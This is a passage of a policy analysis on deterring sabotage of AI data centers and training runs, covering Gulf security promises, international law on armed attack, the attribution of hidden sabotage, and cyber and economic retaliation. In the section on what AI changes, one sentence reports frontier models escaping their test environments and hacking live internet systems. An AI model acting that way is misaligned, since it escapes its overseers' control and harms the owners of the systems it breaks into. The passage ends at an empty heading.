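Many Americans responded to the interview on social media by jokingly inviting Iran to bomb the data centers in their own neighborhoods. The industry is unpopular. In the November elections, voters backed all but one of 41 local measures to restrict AI data centers. But people who dislike a data center may still be furious if a foreign missile kills the people working in it, so a foreign government would be taking a risk if it assumed that Americans would not support a war over one. The surveys described earlier asked about attacks on power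 plants, which people want to keep, so they may overstate how much support a president would have after a bloodless attack on a data center.

### American promises in the Gulf

Extended deterrence is a promise to retaliate for attacks on an ally or on assets in another country. The United States may want it for AI because its companies are building large data centers abroad, especially in the Gulf. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a growing interdependence between Washington, which supplies the technology, and the Gulf states, which it relies on to expand AI quickly. Brookings warns that if training clusters become concentrated overseas, the United States may have to take on new commitments to defend them, a situation somewhat like its dependence on chip factories in Taiwan.

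America's record of fighting for economic assets in the Gulf is mixed. In 1987 it put American flags on Kuwaiti oil tankers so that its navy could protect them from Iran. When an Iranian missile hit one of these tankers that October, American ships destroyed Iranian oil platforms. But in September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants and knocked out about half of the country's production. Washington blamed Iran and responded with sanctions and extra troops. Few data centers will soon matter as much to the world economy as those plants did, so the 2019 response would give a rival good reason to doubt that the United States would go to war over a data center.

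Washington has since made a firmer promise to one Gulf state, Qatar. After Israel bombed Hamas officials there in September 2025, the White House responded with an executive order, published on October 1. Under the order, the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security, and promises to take diplomatic, economic and, if necessary, military measures. A large data center could easily count as critical infrastructure. But the Senate never voted on the order, as it would have on a treaty, and any president can revoke it. A president could also keep the promise with diplomatic measures alone.

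Iran put Qatar on its list of technology targets in March despite the order. It also hit the Amazon site in Bahrain, even though Bahrain had signed a security agreement with Washington in 2023. These are poor tests of the promises, because the United States was already bombing Iran when Iran launched the drones, so Iran could not have avoided the penalty by leaving the data centers alone. A promise to defend a data center works best against a state that is at peace with the United States and wants to stay that way.

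Investors and host governments have to judge whether the United States would retaliate for an attack. The most important case is Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and several partners announced in 2025. The original plan covered ten square miles, and Iran has threatened the site by name. The Council on Foreign Relations says the project is reportedly under review and cites a September Reuters report that the UAE revised its plans because of the Iranian attacks. If that is right, Iran has delayed or shrunk a future AI site by hitting less important ones, and the prospect of American retaliation did not reassure the project's funders. They may also have had commercial reasons to reconsider.

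Emily Harding, who directs the intelligence program at CSIS, wants a much broader promise. In CSIS's commentary on the March strikes, she proposes that Washington treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. She would leave the list of companies vague and meet the first test with "decisive force". Such a policy would cover a data center in Dubai as well as one in Virginia. It would also give every hostile state thousands of places to test American resolve, most of which would not be worth a war. If Washington ignored an attack on a minor office, it would weaken the promise for more important sites. Schneider's advice to threaten retaliation only for specific targets seems sounder, especially if Washington stationed air defenses beside the two or three campuses it promised to defend.

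Even that promise would be weaker than one to defend American soil. A Chinese or Iranian planner who wanted to damage American AI while keeping the risk of war low would look first at sites abroad. The Modern War Institute notes that sites inside the United States and China are protected from all but the most aggressive attacks. As long as companies train their leading models at home, this weakness mainly affects the less important part of the industry.

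### When sabotage is an armed attack

International law also affects whether a threat is believable, because governments want their allies' support and often need their bases. Under a 1960 agreement, for example, the United States has to consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there. The Japanese government would find it much harder to agree to a strike that most lawyers considered illegal.

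The United Nations Charter bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 makes an exception for self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, count as armed attacks. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force.

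A missile strike that destroyed an American data center would almost certainly qualify under either view. Hacking is harder to classify. In the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, legal experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it wrecked centrifuges, but they split over whether it was an armed attack. Sabotage that burned out thousands of chips would raise the same dispute. Corrupting a training run breaks nothing physical, so many lawyers would probably not call it force at all. In 2019, however, France's defense ministry said that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage. A government that had lost a model worth billions could cite that position, although few other states have gone so far.

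The location of the site matters too. In a 2003 case about oil platforms that American forces had destroyed, the International Court of Justice held that an earlier attack on an American-owned tanker did not amount to an attack on the United States, because the tanker was not flying an American flag. By the same reasoning, an attack on Amazon's building in the UAE is an attack on the UAE. The Emirati government could ask Washington to help defend it, but Washington could not claim to be the victim merely because an American company owned the servers. Harding's proposal would have to overcome this objection, which would be easier if American soldiers or government systems were on the site.

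### Self-defense or revenge

After an armed attack, the victim may use only necessary and proportionate force to defend itself. Lawyers usually judge proportionality by what is needed to stop the attack or prevent the next one, so the response need not match the original damage or use the same kind of weapon. Bombing a missile base that is about to fire again easily passes this test. The main appeal of retaliating in kind, such as by bombing the saboteur's data centers, is that it could restore the balance in AI. That aim is much harder to defend legally, because slowing a competitor is not a recognized purpose of self-defense.

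Lawyers call it an armed reprisal when a victim strikes to punish an attacker after the danger has passed. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that states have a duty to refrain from reprisals involving force. This is a problem for deterrence by punishment, in which a state promises to retaliate after the harm is done. Even the threat may be illegal, since the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using it in the same circumstances would be. A government can reduce the problem by presenting its policy as a promise to stop further attacks.

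The oil platforms case is the closest the court has come to judging retaliation against economic targets. The United States argued that it had attacked the platforms in self-defense after a missile hit a reflagged tanker in 1987 and a mine damaged an American frigate in 1988. The court decided that the evidence against Iran was inadequate for both incidents and that destroying the platforms had not been necessary. It also found that the 1988 operation, which included attacks on several Iranian warships, was out of proportion to a mine strike that had killed nobody. If a state relied on secret intelligence to justify bombing data centers over sabotage that killed nobody, its case would have the same weaknesses.

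States have often ignored these limits with few consequences. The court ruled fifteen years after the platforms burned, and Iran received no compensation. President Bill Clinton cited Article 51 when he attacked Iraq's intelligence headquarters in 1993, more than two months after the failed plot against Bush, and the Security Council did not condemn him. A rival should therefore not count on the law to protect it from an angry great power. Legal doubts are more likely to give a hesitant government another reason to do nothing or to retaliate without force.

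### When a data center is a lawful target

Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict applies to both sides, whoever started it. An attacker may hit a building only if the building makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. Even a strike that kills nobody can harm many civilians. Yandex's data centers, for example, handled payments, taxis and email for millions of people.

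Russia claimed that the data center in Dnipro processed satellite images for an army. If that is true, the data center is a lawful target. A site that trains a commercial chatbot is normally a civilian object. Many AI data centers fall between these two cases because both civilians and armed forces use them.

The hardest case is a site training a model that nobody has used yet. The law lets an attacker consider a building's intended future use as well as its present one. If a government openly planned to give the finished model to its armed forces, its enemy could argue that the site already qualified as a military target. But the military advantage of attacking it must be definite at the time, and a hope of preventing superintelligence some years from now may be too speculative. This obstacle applies both to the original saboteur and to a victim that wants to respond in kind.

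Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1977 treaty that forbids attacking civilian objects in reprisal, so Zelensky's statement that Ukraine was responding in kind would not make the Yandex strikes lawful. Ukraine would have to show that those sites were contributing to Russia's war.

The United States, which never ratified the treaty, defines military targets more broadly, to include objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort. It could therefore more easily justify bombing a rival's AI industry during a war, and its enemies could use the same argument against American data centers.

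## Can hidden sabotage be proved, and would a cyber reply deter it?

If a hacker or an insider spoils a training run, the victim may never find out that it was attacked, whereas a missile strike on a data center is obvious. A government has to establish that an attack took place, and then who was responsible, before it can retaliate in any domain.

### Sabotage or bad luck

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for months, and some of them are always failing. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that training on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers attributed most of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A run can also finish normally and produce a mediocre model. Nobody blamed a foreign government when Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, reportedly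 because it had improved too little.

The MAIM proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on this confusion. The paper points out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, which gives a saboteur cover, and that some attacks leave few visible signs. It presents this as an advantage because a hidden attack should cause little diplomatic trouble. But secrecy suits sabotage better than deterrence. A company that thinks it had bad luck will start the run again, and its government won't learn that a rival is determined to stop it.

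Even a good investigation can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose, using invented figures, one serious failure in ten is sabotage, and investigators flag 80 percent of the sabotage but also 5 percent of ordinary failures. Out of 100 failures, they would flag eight cases of sabotage and four or five ordinary failures, so a flagged failure has about a 64 percent chance of being sabotage. If only one failure in 100 is sabotage, the chance drops to about 14 percent. Officials who have never seen a confirmed case will probably start by assuming a rate closer to one in 100.

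Companies save copies of a model during training, so one spoiled run may set them back by weeks rather than years. A rival that wants a longer delay has to keep interfering, and each new failure is harder to explain as bad luck, though Stuxnet's victims seem to have accepted that explanation for months.

### The company as first witness

An AI company's own engineers would probably be the first to suspect sabotage. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds intrusion while investigating a breach of its own network. By then the hackers had been inside government networks for months, and the agencies responsible for protecting those networks had missed them. An AI company would have the logs, the damaged model and the staff who understand both, so investigators would depend on its cooperation.

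A company might not want to share evidence that it was sabotaged. Disclosing an attack could alarm investors and customers and bring in government inspectors. A company could also be tempted to claim sabotage falsely, since a foreign attack is a better excuse for a disappointing model than poor engineering. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, finds that companies rarely report physical intrusions at data centers to the authorities because nothing requires them to. A law that protects companies from liability when they share information about hackers lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until September 30, 2026.

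The first organization to detect sabotage might also be much less capable than an AI laboratory. Data centers depend on outside suppliers for electricity and water, and the American Security Project notes that most of the water systems serving the big clusters are small public utilities with few IT staff. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group found in American infrastructure, spent ten months in the network of the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

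### From suspicion to proof

Investigators try to identify intruders by comparing their code, servers and habits with those in earlier cases, but skilled attackers can route their work through several countries, hire outsiders and leave false clues. Even finding the computer that an attack came from does not identify the person who ordered it. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye therefore stresses human sources and other intelligence as well as technical evidence. He calls attribution "a matter of degree" and thinks governments can often establish enough to make some deterrence possible.

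How much proof a state needs depends on whom it has to convince, and Nye distinguishes three audiences. The victim's government wants high confidence but can rely on secret evidence. The attacker knows what it did but can't tell how much the victim has found out, so it has some fear of exposure even if its deception is perfect. The public at home and abroad may need to be persuaded that retaliation is just, without having seen the secret evidence.

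After hackers wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government blamed North Korea without fully explaining how it knew. Many technical experts refused to believe it. They became less skeptical after the press reported that American spies had already been inside North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source. If the US discovered the sabotage of an AI project through its secret access to a Chinese ministry, it would likewise have to choose between showing its evidence and protecting its source. Nye expects private investigators to help, since a company can publish its findings without exposing any spies.

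Proof also takes time. The US government formally blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds hack in April 2021, four months after FireEye reported the breach and more than a year after the hackers had tampered with the software. Four months is reasonably quick by historical standards, but in an AI race a different project might be in the lead by the time the investigation ended.

In the earlier model, *a* was the chance that the victim identifies the attacker. For hidden sabotage, *a* is the product of several chances. If the victim has a 50 percent chance of realizing that a failed run was sabotaged, and then a 60 percent chance of becoming confident about the right state, *a* is 30 percent. In the starting case, the threatened harm, C, then has to exceed 1,000 instead of 600. If the government will retaliate only when it has evidence it can publish, and it has such evidence half the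 time, *a* falls to 15 percent and C has to exceed 2,000. Better monitoring inside the company, enough to raise the first figure from 50 to 90 percent, would lower the required C to about 1,100. A government that wants to deter hidden sabotage with threats might therefore gain more by helping AI companies recognize it than by buying more missiles.

### Punishing the wrong state

A government could avoid some of this delay by retaliating on weaker evidence, but it would make more mistakes. In the first invented example, if it retaliated whenever investigators flagged a failure, about 36 percent of its retaliation would be for accidents. Mistaken blame weakens the threat, as in the earlier model.

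Early guesses about who was behind a hack have been wrong before. When thieves stole 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but Nye recounts that American prosecutors traced the theft to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Sabotage of an AI project could also be the work of someone other than a rival state. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked equipment outside data centers with homemade explosives, and it considers Americans more likely than foreign agents to physically attack a site in the United States.

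A third state might also want the victim to blame the wrong country, a danger Nye calls "catalytic entrapment". In February 2018, malware containing code that imitated North Korean hackers' work disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Within weeks, American officials were telling reporters that Russia was responsible, although the Justice Department did not charge any Russian officers until October 2020. The deception failed fairly quickly, but an attack on a sports event had lower stakes. A country that trailed both the United States and China in AI would have a reason to try much harder if it could provoke them into wrecking each other's projects.

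This is a reason to choose retaliation that can wait, or that a government can reverse if it turns out to be wrong. Nye mentions one penalty that doesn't require identifying the attacker. The victim can publish the attacker's code so that everyone fixes the flaws it relied on. An attacker that spent years and a great deal of money finding those flaws would lose something valuable. But a state might value holding back a rival's AI program far more than the flaws it would lose, so this would rarely be enough to deter sabotage.

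### What AI changes

An AI model can now itself be the source of a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (August 2026) describes frontier models escaping their test environments and hacking live systems on the internet. A government could mistake such an accident, like the July incident at Hugging Face, for sabotage.

There is less evidence that AI makes attackers harder to identify. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Because the attackers used Claude through Anthropic's own service, the company could study their instructions and shut down their accounts. Attackers who run a downloaded model on private machines leave no such record with its developer, and a well-funded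 intelligence service would presumably do that instead.

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory model that treats AI as a form of national power. Two rival countries can each build up their own computing power or degrade the other's. According to the article, cyber operations and similar methods leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. The model is qualitative, and its designers call their forecasts notional, so it adds little to Nye's earlier argument about attribution.

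### Hacking back

A government that is sure who sabotaged its AI project could retaliate by hacking the attacker. This would match the offense, probably kill nobody and carry less risk of war than bombing. But the government needs access to the right network on the day it wants to retaliate. Its hackers have to gain that access months or years earlier and keep it secret, and they can lose it whenever the target replaces its equipment or updates its software, which AI companies do constantly.

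Nye writes that hackers also cannot know in advance when the effects of their tools will appear, how far they will spread or how long they will last. Even after a cyberattack, the attacker may have to guess what damage it did, whereas a satellite photograph shows which buildings an air raid destroyed. A tool that works may also work only once, and Gartzke and Lindsay's cyber commitment problem makes it hard to use as a threat beforehand.

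Retaliating in kind might also fail to deter the attacker, who could mistake a quietly spoiled training run for bad luck. The victim could announce what it had done, but it would then lose its access and its deniability, and the attacker might still insist that the run had failed on its own.

A cyber threat can work differently if the rival discovers the access and cannot easily remove it. Nye wonders whether Russia and China meant the United States to find some of the malware in its power grid, as a warning. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If that account is right, Beijing was willing to get some deterrent value from access it could no longer hide. This kind of threat targets power and water, which the public cannot do without. A similar American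 threat against China would be frightening, but carrying it out would endanger hospitals in response to the loss of an AI model.

The record of cyber retaliation as a deterrent is not encouraging. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, instead attacked computers that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on tankers. American officials said the damage lasted for months. That September, Washington blamed Iran for an attack on Saudi oil plants. The cyberattack may have made it harder for Iran to attack ships, but it evidently did not frighten Iran into restraint.

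### Other ways to dissuade a saboteur

Nye thinks a government that relies only on threats of punishment will neglect other ways to prevent attacks. He compares deterring hackers to deterring crime, which a state can reduce but never eliminate, and lists four means of deterrence.

| Means | How it might discourage sabotage of AI | Must the victim know who did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The attacker expects to suffer afterwards | Yes |
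| Denial | Monitoring, backups and spare capacity leave little to gain | No |
| Entanglement | The attack would also hurt the attacker's own economy | No |
| Norms | The attacker would lose standing with other governments | Yes, at least in public |

Nye writes in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that attribution is crucial for punishment but unimportant for denial and entanglement. Both therefore have a large advantage over punishment against hidden sabotage. If an AI project can recover quickly, an attack on it gains little, even if no one identifies the attacker. But Nye admits that at least some attacks by a major power's military or intelligence agencies will get through most defenses.

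Nye's example of entanglement is a Chinese attack on the American power grid, which would hurt China because the two economies depend on each other. Sabotaging one AI laboratory would do China much less harm. Entanglement also looks weaker than it did when he wrote, because both governments have spent years trying to depend less on each other's technology. Norms have weakened too. *Going on the Offensive* (Wei Ren Tan, 2026), an article for an alliance of technology companies, reports that more governments are building up their offensive cyber forces and lowering the threshold for using them.

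### Persistent engagement

Cyber Command adopted a different approach in 2018. Under "persistent engagement", its hackers operate continuously in foreign networks to find hostile hackers and disrupt their work, rather than waiting to punish a serious attack. Richard Harknett, a political scientist who helped develop the theory behind this, argues that states in cyberspace are always in contact and always able to gain by acting, so a threat to respond later leaves the initiative with the other side.

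The argument fits AI sabotage quite well. A threat to punish fails if the victim never notices the attack, but a force that disrupts the attacker's preparations can help even if no one proves who ruined a training run. In the model's terms, disruption lowers *p*, the chance that the sabotage works, instead of raising C. It might also raise *a*, since hackers already watching a rival's intelligence service are more likely to see it plan an attack.

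The main objection comes from Jack Snyder and Jay Healey (2026), who accept in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* that disrupting adversaries may harm them but doubt that it will lead to long-term stability. Harknett (2026) replied in October with *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*. The dispute matters for AI because, as Nye points out, it is sometimes hard to tell in advance whether an intruder's code is there to spy or to destroy. If American hackers entered a Chinese laboratory's systems to look for signs of a planned attack, they could be mistaken for saboteurs, and China might respond by attacking first.

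Opinion has shifted since Nye wrote. Fewer people now think attribution is too hard for punishment to work, a view that was common in the Pentagon around 2010. The US government adopted persistent engagement, although scholars still disagree about where it leads. Officials also favor punishment again, but they have little new evidence that threatening hackers works. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* welcomes the government's latest plan and says it is "past time to restore deterrence" in cyberspace, which implies that the United States does not have it now. Ferren and colleagues reached the same conclusion in September.

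### What Washington promises

The White House set out the current American position in *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026). The administration promises to act "swiftly, deliberately, and proactively" against cyber threats and adds, "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." The Obama administration also made a cross-domain threat in 2011, when it reserved the right to respond with diplomatic, informational, military and economic means.

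The 2026 strategy lists data centers as critical infrastructure and promises to secure the "AI technology stack", which covers the data, equipment and models that American AI depends on. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington cares about attacks on AI projects, but the strategy doesn't specify what kind of attack would bring a response outside cyberspace. The successes cited in the strategy also provide little evidence about retaliation for hacking. They include the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In both cases, hackers supported a military operation that Washington had chosen for other reasons.

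National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that month that adversaries' view of the risks did not seem to be "calibrated correctly", according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats* (2026). They may have learned that view from experience. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook* criticizes the strategy for not identifying Russia and China as the most aggressive adversaries, and says both have repeatedly targeted American infrastructure without a meaningful response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats* questions whether Cyber Command, which has struggled to find enough trained people, can support a war and run large disruption campaigns at the same time. In September the Pentagon was preparing its own strategy, which emphasized offensive operations,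 according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026).

### Are AI data centers critical infrastructure?

Data centers are critical infrastructure in the ordinary sense of the term, and the White House now calls them that. But neither AI nor data centers are among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the US government formally designates. Officials generally treat data centers as part of the information technology and communications sectors. In 2026 Congressman Andy Ogles complained that no agency was clearly responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data center, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The United Kingdom recognizes data centers as a separate sector, and witnesses before Congress urged the United States to do the same, according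 to MeriTalk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure too. It cites the legal definition, which covers systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. A data center that runs hospital and banking software could meet this test today, but a half-trained model that nobody uses yet would have trouble meeting it, for much the same reason that its loss fits badly into the 2018 nuclear wording. The group tries to address this by including model designs and trained models in its proposed sector.

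Designation as critical infrastructure mainly brings help, such as threat intelligence and an incident response team, and does not commit the government to retaliate. It could still make a threat of retaliation more credible, because a rival would know which sites Washington had singled out, and a president who ignored an attack on one would look weaker. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates the protection of critical sectors, may be able to cover AI companies without creating a new sector. CyberScoop reports that a program launched in July lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* describes a move toward protecting the "crown jewels" that adversaries are most likely to attack, which is close to Schneider's advice to limit threats to specific targets. Congress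 has also ordered the Pentagon to study how to deter cyberattacks on military data systems and the infrastructure behind them, with results due this month.

### What Beijing says

China's government says that it opposes all hacking and denies any part in Volt Typhoon, which its cybersecurity agencies have called an American invention. In October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's official time. China and the United States both accepted a set of voluntary UN norms in 2015, including one against damaging other states' critical infrastructure with cyber operations.

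The United States and China disagree more about how a victim may respond. The United States claims a right of self-defense against the most serious cyberattacks. China has been wary of applying that right to cyberspace, and UN talks broke down in 2017 partly because several governments, reportedly including China's, would not endorse doing so. China has published no threshold at which it would answer hacking with military force. This leaves it free to choose its response, but an American saboteur would have little idea what retaliation to fear.

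Chinese rules from 2021 define critical information infrastructure broadly, to include systems in fields such as communications, energy, finance and defense technology, and any other system whose loss could seriously harm national security. A leading AI data center would easily fit this definition, but Beijing does not publish a list of designated sites. Under the country's cybersecurity law, the police may freeze the assets of foreigners who seriously damage such infrastructure.

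## Would economic retaliation deter sabotage?

A government could threaten a saboteur with economic penalties, such as freezing its assets. Governments often impose such penalties, and they rarely start a war, so a rival has good reason to believe the threat. It is less clear that the penalties would hurt a saboteur enough, or soon enough, to protect an AI project.

### Five economic levers

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it hurts | What it costs the user | How the target adapts |
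|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking tools | The United States and its allies | Months for chips, years for tools | Lost sales, friction with allies | Smuggling, rented foreign computing, homemade chips |
| Critical minerals | Mostly China | Weeks to months | Customers who leave for good | Stockpiles, then new mines and refineries |
| Financial sanctions | Mostly the United States and Europe | Days | Disrupted markets, less trust in the dollar | Payments in other currencies |
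| Market access | Both | Months to years | Higher prices, lost exports | Other customers and suppliers |
| Asset seizure | Any state where the rival keeps property | Hours to freeze, years to confiscate | A worse reputation with foreign investors | Moving wealth elsewhere beforehand |

The chip controls have the most direct effect on AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. It predicted that China would respond by concealing its largest sites and pooling its chips so that at least one laboratory could keep up with the Americans. Pooling would stop working once a single leading model needed millions of chips.

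Tighter controls can slow a company within months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, and that this interval is expected to grow to a year or more if the company loses all access to computing power abroad. That delay is comparable to the one a ruined training run would cause, and Washington can impose it without a cyberattack.

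China's strongest economic threat is to restrict mineral exports. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and they go into the magnets in electric cars and missiles. China began requiring export licenses for some of them in April 2025, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. But mineral controls would hurt American industry in general, including companies like Ford that don't train AI models, long before they stopped a data center that already had its chips.

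Financial penalties are the fastest form of economic retaliation. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China held around $700 billion in US government bonds in 2025, so it has more to lose, but freezing those bonds would also frighten every other foreign lender to the United States. Restricting market access is slower and usually milder. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. The companies lost few customers as a result.

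### Export controls are not sabotage

Export controls can also slow a rival's AI program, but they aren't sabotage, because they don't damage anything that belongs to the rival. A government that refuses to sell chips is withholding its own country's goods, and the buyer keeps its data centers, models and staff.

International law generally lets a state take unfriendly steps that break no legal obligation, such as refusing to sell a product, without first proving that the other side did wrong. A victim that strongly suspects sabotage but can't prove it could therefore tighten export controls at once. Trade agreements limit this freedom, though governments routinely get around the limits by citing national security.

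China has protested against the controls without calling them an attack. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that Washington has "abused export controls". If the Chinese government later chose sabotage, it might still describe the sabotage as a response to years of economic pressure.

### Chips for magnets

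The United States imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). When the Biden administration widened them in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Washington kept the chip controls even though China makes 99 percent of the world's raw gallium.

The larger fight of 2025 began with tariffs. The Deccan Herald reports that President Trump announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods on April 2, and that two days later China matched it and restricted exports of rare earths. The restrictions covered seven elements, according to the law firm Pillsbury, including the dysprosium and terbium used in powerful magnets. Within two weeks, American tariffs had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs 125 percent. Washington had also told Nvidia that it needed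 a license to sell China the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls.

A truce signed in Geneva on May 12 cut the tariffs but began to break down almost immediately. CSIS's *London Calling* explains that the two governments disagreed about whether China had promised to lift the rare-earth controls. At the end of May, Washington told companies to stop shipping chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, Washington lifted the software controls and began processing H20 licenses, while China promised to license rare earths, according to the business group AmCham China.

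The second round began in late September, when the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its controls and, for the first time, claimed authority over foreign goods that contained Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Investors lost more than $1.5 trillion in two days (Bruegel, *Escalating US-China rare earth tensions signal determination to decouple*, 2025).

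At the end of October, Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended the wider blacklist and lowered some tariffs. Exporters still need licenses for the seven elements that China restricted in April 2025, so the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) was too optimistic in presenting the truce as effectively eliminating China's controls.

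On November 9, 2026, a day before the truce would have lapsed, the two governments extended it to January 10. A week later Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using American AI chips in foreign data centers. The new rule also requires licenses for chip sales to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Beijing threatened countermeasures but then extended its pause on the gallium ban to January 27. A Chinese scholar of American politics says in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

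### Did China's reply help its AI companies?

China did regain access to some chips. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained why Nvidia could sell the H20 there again by saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive had met Trump a few days earlier, so lobbying may also have helped. Lutnick also wanted to keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology for commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) concludes only that Chinese pressure "likely played a role".

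Access to the H20 was a modest gain for China. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and Chinese regulators soon discouraged companies from buying it. That December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, though he did not publicly link the decision to minerals.

China gained more from the restrictions Washington chose not to impose. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American government committee approved export blacklisting for the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reports that the administration also shelved limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers. In that article, Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator,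 said China's leverage over rare earths "ties the president's hands".

The threat of new mineral controls therefore seems to have deterred much of Washington's planned economic pressure for about a year. It is the best recent evidence that an economic threat can restrain a great power. But it did not end the core chip controls or prevent the rule of November 2026. Trump also wanted China to buy soybeans and aircraft, so he might have delayed some of the measures anyway.

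Officials had designed some of the shelved measures partly to keep China from getting into a position to sabotage critical infrastructure. China's economic leverage therefore weakened American defenses as well as penalties.

### Threats compared with sanctions

The best-known study of sanctions, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 204 cases and counts 34 percent as at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the sanctioning state wanted a modest change of policy and about a fifth when it wanted to stop a military adventure. An earlier edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40. He rejected many of the others because military force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in.

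These counts mostly omit threats that succeeded without being carried out. Suppose a government threatens 100 hypothetical countries with sanctions and 40 give in at once. It sanctions the other 60, and 15 of those give in. The imposed sanctions worked in 25 percent of cases, but threats and sanctions together worked in 55 percent. Counting only imposed sanctions makes the threat look weaker than it was, because it leaves out the countries that gave in most readily. Daniel Drezner made this argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), where he found that the most successful pressure often ended before anyone imposed sanctions.

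Later researchers therefore collected threats as well. The largest such dataset, by Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, of which roughly two in five involved threats that were never carried out. Many of the cases are trade disputes, often between friendly countries, in which the target loses fairly little by giving in. Governments also tend to make the threats they expect to work, which raises the measured success rate. If a country quietly drops a plan because it fears sanctions, researchers may never hear of it.

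Rivals are harder to coerce with sanctions than friends are. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argues that a state expecting further conflict with the sanctioning country will resist, because any concession could weaken it in the next dispute. The United States and China clearly expect further conflict with each other.

Russia is the most discouraging case. Western governments spent months threatening severe sanctions if it invaded Ukraine. Four days before the invasion, Vice President Kamala Harris said the purpose of the sanctions "has always been and continues to be deterrence". A month after the invasion, President Biden said, "Sanctions never deter." He overstated the point, because when a threat of sanctions works, the sanctions are never imposed. But Putin accepted a very large economic risk for something he considered vital. Russia's economy shrank only slightly in 2022 and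 grew the following year, helped by oil sales to China and India.

### Sanctions and indictments for hacking

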